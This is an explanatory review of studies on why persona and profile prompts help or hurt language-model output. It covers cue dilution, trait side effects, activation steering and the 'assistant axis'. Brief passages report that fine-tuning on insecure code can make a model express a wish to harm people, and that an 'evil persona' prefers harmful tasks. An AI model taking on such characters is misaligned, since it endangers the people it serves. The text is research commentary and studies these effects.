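In an experiment on medical questions, Ansari and colleagues found that all eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than other judges did. This is less of a worry for Ji's experiment because both answers in a pair came from the same model. Ji and colleagues still had four judges rescore 200 pairs written by Qwen3.5-397B. All four scored the answers with a role higher on completeness, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. The gain in depth was 0.35 points with the original judge, 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 with GPT-5.4 and only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8.

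With the original judge, this model's gain on the full set was 0.96. A random sample of 200 pairs would almost never fall that far short, so these pairs were probably not typical. The main analysis includes only tasks with medium or high "discrimination", a term the paper doesn't define. If it means that a role tends to make a difference on those tasks, the headline gains overstate how much a role helps with an ordinary request.

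Three people also scored 100 pairs with the same checklists, without knowing which answer came from the prompt with the role. They agreed with the judge about as well as with one another, and especially closely on expert depth. So the judge seems to apply the checklists much as people do. But a model wrote the questions, and the three people never chose which answer they preferred.

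## Explanations for why profile cues help or hurt

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why persona cues help in some experiments and hurt in others. Several could be true at once, but some have much stronger evidence than others. The best evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing in the prompt or inside the model and record the effect. Explanations without such evidence are conjectures that researchers made after seeing their results.

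| Explanation | What it predicts | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| A biography or trait is too indirect to determine wording | Cues about wording help more than facts about the person | Partly, by changing the detail in prompts |
| Extra cues dilute better ones, or merely lengthen the prompt | Each cue matters less as others join it | Yes for the weakening, no for its cause |
| A role favours instruction following over recall | Knowledge tests suffer while format and tone improve | No, conjecture |
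| The model fills gaps with stereotypes | One cue changes traits that the prompt never mentions | Yes for the side effects, no for stereotypes as the cause |
| Post-training pulls personas back towards the assistant | Characters unlike the assistant are the hardest to play | Yes for taking on a role, no for the quality of the output |

### Too indirect to determine the wording

In the novel experiment, Zhang and colleagues thought the profiles did poorly because they were indirect signals. Knowing that Stephen King worked in an industrial laundry rules out almost no sentences, whereas an instruction to write short sentences rules out many. This explanation also fits the car-search experiment, where the Big Five cue came as instructions about wording. Doan and colleagues came closest to testing it by varying what the profiles contained. When their profiles described how a person writes, far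 more rewrites adopted that person's style, though these fuller profiles were also six times as long.

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) located 385 trait scales, such as warm to cold, in the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B. They then ran the quoted lines of 256 fictional characters through the model and compared the resulting trait scores with people's ratings of those characters. The median correlation, a rough measure of how closely wording and character are connected, was 0.33, so dialogue carries some information about personality. But the scores and ratings sometimes disagreed. Little John's blunt lines, for example, scored as cold, although people rate him as a warm companion. A writer told only that a character is warm would be unlikely to produce those lines.

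In ordinary conversation, an assigned trait may hardly show at all. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, Big Five traits or politics. The models filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, and chatted about subjects such as music and family. GPT-4o labelled the characteristics that came across in the open-ended texts. Reusens and colleagues measured consistency by entropy:

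entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) ÷ log(number of possible labels)

Here P(x) is the share of responses with label x. The entropy is 0 if every response is labeled happy, 0.47 if nine out of ten are, and 1 if the responses are split evenly between happy and sad.

Across the whole experiment, models expressed assigned characteristics more consistently than unassigned ones, but in the chats the difference was not statistically significant. The cue may be too indirect, since politics rarely come up when someone describes their taste in music. The models' defaults could also explain the result. If a model is cheerful and agreeable whatever its persona, its unassigned traits will look consistent too.

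A model could ignore an irrelevant cue, so indirectness can explain why a profile cue has no effect, but not why adding a profile to the best novel prompt halved readers' ratings.

### Weaker cues in fuller prompts

Profile cues may hurt output by diluting the effect of other instructions. If each cue reduces the influence of the others, a life story could weaken a style guide in the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues found something similar, in that a trait lost most of its effect when it was placed in a full profile.

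In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' internal activity differs between personas. They started with personas that had only an age and a sex, then added education, decision-making style and background. Each persona answered the same questions about topics such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer activity over each persona's answers to get one list of numbers per persona, then calculated the average distance between these lists.

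| Model | Age and sex | + education | + decision style | + background | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 55% |

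More detail made the personas more alike. If the cues' effects simply added up, the distances would have grown, because two personas that differ in age still differ in age after each gets an education. (A figure caption in the paper gives other distances for the richest personas, so the exact sizes are uncertain.)

If a model simply averaged its cues, adding more would bring personas closer together. With k independent and equally influential cues, the distance between personas is proportional to 1 ÷ √k, so going from two cues to five cuts it by 1 − √(2/5), or 37%. The distance shrank by no more than that in the base models. It shrank by more in the post-trained models, and about four-fifths of their drop came with the first added cue, education. Averaging would predict an 18% drop at that step, but the actual drops were 44% to 47%. One possible reason is that a model given only age and sex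 exaggerates both, and does so less once it has any other cue.

Length alone doesn't explain the contraction. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the attributes fixed and expanded the description from 15 tokens to 2,050, the distance in post-trained Qwen 72B stayed between 13.1 and 15.4, with no steady trend. Rewording the personas also made little difference. From these results, they conclude that attributes interfere with one another inside the model, but they did not test this directly, for example by adding an attribute irrelevant to the questions, such as a blood type.

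Models often exaggerate the differences between people, so greater distance isn't necessarily better, and the behavioural results are more useful. Personas with only an age and a sex predicted with 70.0% accuracy whether a marketing email would get many clicks, compared with 58.6% for detailed profiles of the brand's ideal customers and 50.0% with no persona. But ideal customers are a different group from the general public, so the two sets of personas differ in more than their amount of detail. In a cleaner test on moral dilemmas, expanding ten personas by 1,200 to 1,500 tokens without adding attributes changed their agreement with human answers by at most 0.04, while the original scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.82.

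These results make length a weak general explanation, but it can still matter where space is tight, as in the novel experiment. Dilution fits that experiment reasonably well, but it also predicts that a good cue should weaken any cue it is combined with, and the car-search cues lost only about a point of their combined gain. The number of cues is evidently not enough to predict the damage, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on the particular attributes. In Qwen 72B, personas built from their more stable combinations were 15.8 apart, and those built from unstable ones were 5.9 apart.

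### Following instructions at the expense of recall

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* found that expert personas improved the format of answers but lowered exam scores. The paper suggests, only as a possibility, that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which leaves less capacity for recalling facts.

The comparison between models gives this explanation some support. As it predicts, models trained more to obey system prompts tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU when given a persona, and they also gained more in refusing harmful requests. But there were only six models, and the researchers ranked them by their own judgement of how far each developer had optimised for system prompts.

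One of their sample answers fits the recall explanation less well. Asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine rolls with a total below 3, when there is only one. This is a counting mistake, not a failure to recall an obscure fact, so the explanation works only if "recall" covers nearly every kind of reasoning.

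The results on format rules are harder to reconcile with the idea that a role puts the model into a general instruction-following mode. Such a mode should make models better at obeying explicit rules, but Ji and colleagues found that roles made them much worse. A defender could reply that the model neglected the other instructions because it was following the role. That reply is the same as the dilution explanation, which needs no separate mechanism for recall.

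In the study's two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, and experts did no better in their own fields than randomly chosen personas. The researchers attribute these gains to the extra text, which they think sets off longer chains of reasoning. If any added text can help these models, it might also hurt the others. An instruction of equal length that assigns no identity would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the persona, and measurements of internal activity during recall might too. The explanation remains conjecture until someone tries one of these.

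### One cue brings in others

A persona prompt describes only a small part of a person, so the model has to fill in the rest. Reusens and colleagues found that their sad persona also came across as more introverted, less conscientious and less open than the happy one. Of the six occupation personas, all but the economist came across as extraverted. Economically right-wing personas and socially authoritarian ones each seemed less agreeable than their opposites.

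They attribute these side effects partly to stereotypes, but some of the effects may be accurate, since happier people do tend to be more extraverted. The experiment included no comparison with real people, so it cannot distinguish stereotypes from correct inferences.

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had models infer demographics from personality rather than the reverse. Five models each read 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and invented a person to match each set, with details including age, sex, race and politics. The 24-item questionnaire, by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, measures extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism and the wish to look good. GPT-4o had produced the answers in an earlier study while simulating a group that was 79% female, with an average age of about 19.

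The researchers then changed the answers to maximize psychoticism and repeated the exercise. Eysenck's psychoticism, which is not a Big Five trait, covers aggression and disregard for convention.

| Model | Women, original answers | Non-binary: original → high psychoticism | Progressive: original → high psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 29% → 89% | 35% → 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 3% → 97% | 9% → 76% |
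| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 0% → 0% | 16% → 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 0% → 0% | 37% → 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 99% |

With the original answers, one model made every invented person a man, and another made nine in ten of them women. A shared stereotype therefore can't be the main cause, and each model seems to have its own default set of characters. None of these sets matched the simulated group in age either. The invented people averaged around 30, and the typical one was a well-educated professional in a large American city.

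Because the researchers changed only the psychoticism answers, the results show that personality cues alone can shift demographics dramatically. The shift towards non-binary people appeared in only two models. Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and they worry that the models associate a minority with antisocial behaviour. A milder explanation is that the models imagined principled nonconformists. The psychoticism items include whether marriage is old-fashioned and whether it is better to go your own way than follow rules, while the unchanged answers described people who almost always practise what they preach. This explanation would still involve a stereotype, but one that links non-binary people with unconventionality rather than danger.

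Raising neuroticism had smaller effects. The share of progressives rose in all five models, for example from 35% to 48% in GPT-4o, and three models invented more women. Both shifts match some findings about real people. Such inferences could make a simulated population more realistic, but they are risky when a model imitates one author, because a prediction about how former laundry workers talk might be right for most of them and wrong for Stephen King.

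Geng and colleagues looked for a source of these associations inside the model. They used 77 million ratings of fictional characters to calculate which traits go together in people's impressions. Then they had Qwen2.5-7B act out both ends of each trait scale and subtracted its average internal activity at one end from that at the other. The relations among the resulting 385 directions had a correlation of 0.77 with those in the human ratings, or 0.71 after the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms. The two main dimensions were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had already found in human impressions.

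If the direction for "friendly" lies close to the one for "forgiving", a prompt that sets one could easily move the other. But Geng and colleagues did not test whether the model uses this structure when it writes. They also studied only one small model, and most of their prompts named a character known for the trait. On a smaller set of traits, leaving out the names lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64.

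### Setting a trait without words

Activation steering sets a trait without adding any text, so neither the length of the prompt nor the wording of a role can cause the result. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, compared it with the P² portraits of Jiang and colleagues. Their best method works as follows:

1. A language model writes 500 first-person statements that express a trait and 500 that express its opposite.
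2. The target model processes each statement as its own answer to "Tell me about yourself", while a program records its internal activity, h, at every layer.
3. The steering direction v is half the difference between the average activity for the two sets of statements.
4. While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of this direction at one layer, so that h becomes h + αv.
5. The researchers raise the strength α until the text stops being fluent, then keep the layer and strength that shifted the trait most.

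The models then described what they would do in various situations, and GPT-5.1 rated the trait from 1 to 5. The overall score rewards high ratings when the aim is to raise a trait and low ratings when the aim is to lower it:

score = average over the five traits of (rating when raised + 6 − rating when lowered)

Steering beat the portraits in 11 of 14 models, and using both beat either alone in 13. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the portraits scored 8.1 out of 10, steering 9.2 and the combination 9.6.

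The comparison somewhat favors steering, because Blas and colleagues tuned the steering for each model and trait but did not tune the portraits. An earlier study that used a similar method and shared two researchers with theirs found that prompts worked better than steering. Blas and colleagues attribute that result to the study's narrow range of steering strengths. A higher score means only that a trait is more extreme, and the answers were at most 64 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't show that steering produces more realistic people.

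Steering one trait also moved the others, with an average correlation of 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B. These correlations measure how consistently the traits moved together, not how far. Such side effects evidently don't require a trait word in the prompt. Some may come from the statements used to find the steering directions, since a model asked to portray a neurotic person probably makes that person disagreeable too.

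Only 46% of these relations had the sign predicted by a standard theory of how the Big Five traits vary together in people. Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found a close match with people's impressions of characters. This weakly suggests that models learn people's beliefs about which traits go together more than the actual relations between traits, but the two studies used different models and methods.

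### The pull of the assistant

The last explanation starts from the character a chatbot plays by default. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They review existing evidence rather than run a new test. For instance, further training on insecure code can make a model express a wish to harm people, which makes more sense if the training changed the character it plays than if it only taught a coding habit.

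Their theory predicts a strong default, but it doesn't imply that the default pulls a prompted persona back, because the other characters should still be available. Reusens and colleagues do report something like this pull. The models they tested tended to be happy, conscientious, agreeable and open unless told otherwise, and had trouble consistently expressing antagonism and low conscientiousness. Post-training is one possible cause. The original training text may also favour these traits, because people seldom describe themselves as lazy or hostile. Reusens and colleagues didn't test base models, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

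Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tested the pull by intervention. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. They then subtracted the average over the fully played roles from the default assistant's activity to get a direction, the assistant axis. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, and bards and ghosts near the other. In a parallel analysis of traits, "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" were at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

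The researchers then steered the models away from the assistant persona while assigning them roles that they normally adopt only partly. When Qwen3 32B was assigned the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With moderate steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering made all three models take on new identities more often, though strong steering led to mystical or theatrical prose. This is good evidence that closeness to the assistant persona limits how fully a model adopts a role.

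Lu and colleagues did not check whether steering made imitations of real people more accurate, so their result isn't yet evidence about quality. A model that plays an economist and invents a birthplace may be no better at economics. Someone could test whether steering improves writing by having a model continue a novel from a profile, with and without steering it away from the assistant persona, and asking readers to compare the results. The model's tendency to return to that persona may already be weaker in such tasks, since requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from it.

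The axis partly predates post-training. Steering base models towards the assistant made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with descriptions of therapists, consultants and other helpers. So the assistant probably developed from helpful human characters in the training text.

The distances between personas that Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured fit this explanation less well than the researchers suggest. They write that alignment amplifies the collapse, because personas in post-trained models lost a larger share of their separation. But these personas started much further apart. In Qwen 72B, the richest personas ended up almost as far apart with post-training (5.90) as without it (5.97). If post-training pulled every persona towards one character, we would expect the post-trained personas to end up closer together. But base models may respond weakly to any persona, which would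 hide such a pull.

Prompted personas can also reverse the assistant's preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two tasks and trained a simple formula to predict the assistant's choices from the model's internal activity. In Gemma 3 27B, an evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's formula still predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. Under the evil persona, the formula rated harmful tasks above harmless ones. The researchers then added the formula's direction to the model's internal activity on one task's text and subtracted it on the other's. Averaged over six personas, this raised the chance of choosing the first task to about 95%, and doing the reverse lowered it to about 5%.

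The personas therefore share part of how they represent what they prefer, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that they share an underlying set of preferences. The evil persona favoured harmful tasks by only 1.15 points on the formula's scale, whereas the assistant favoured harmless ones by 4.52. The evil persona's smaller score could mean that the assistant's preferences still influence it, or it could result from the researchers having trained the formula on the assistant.
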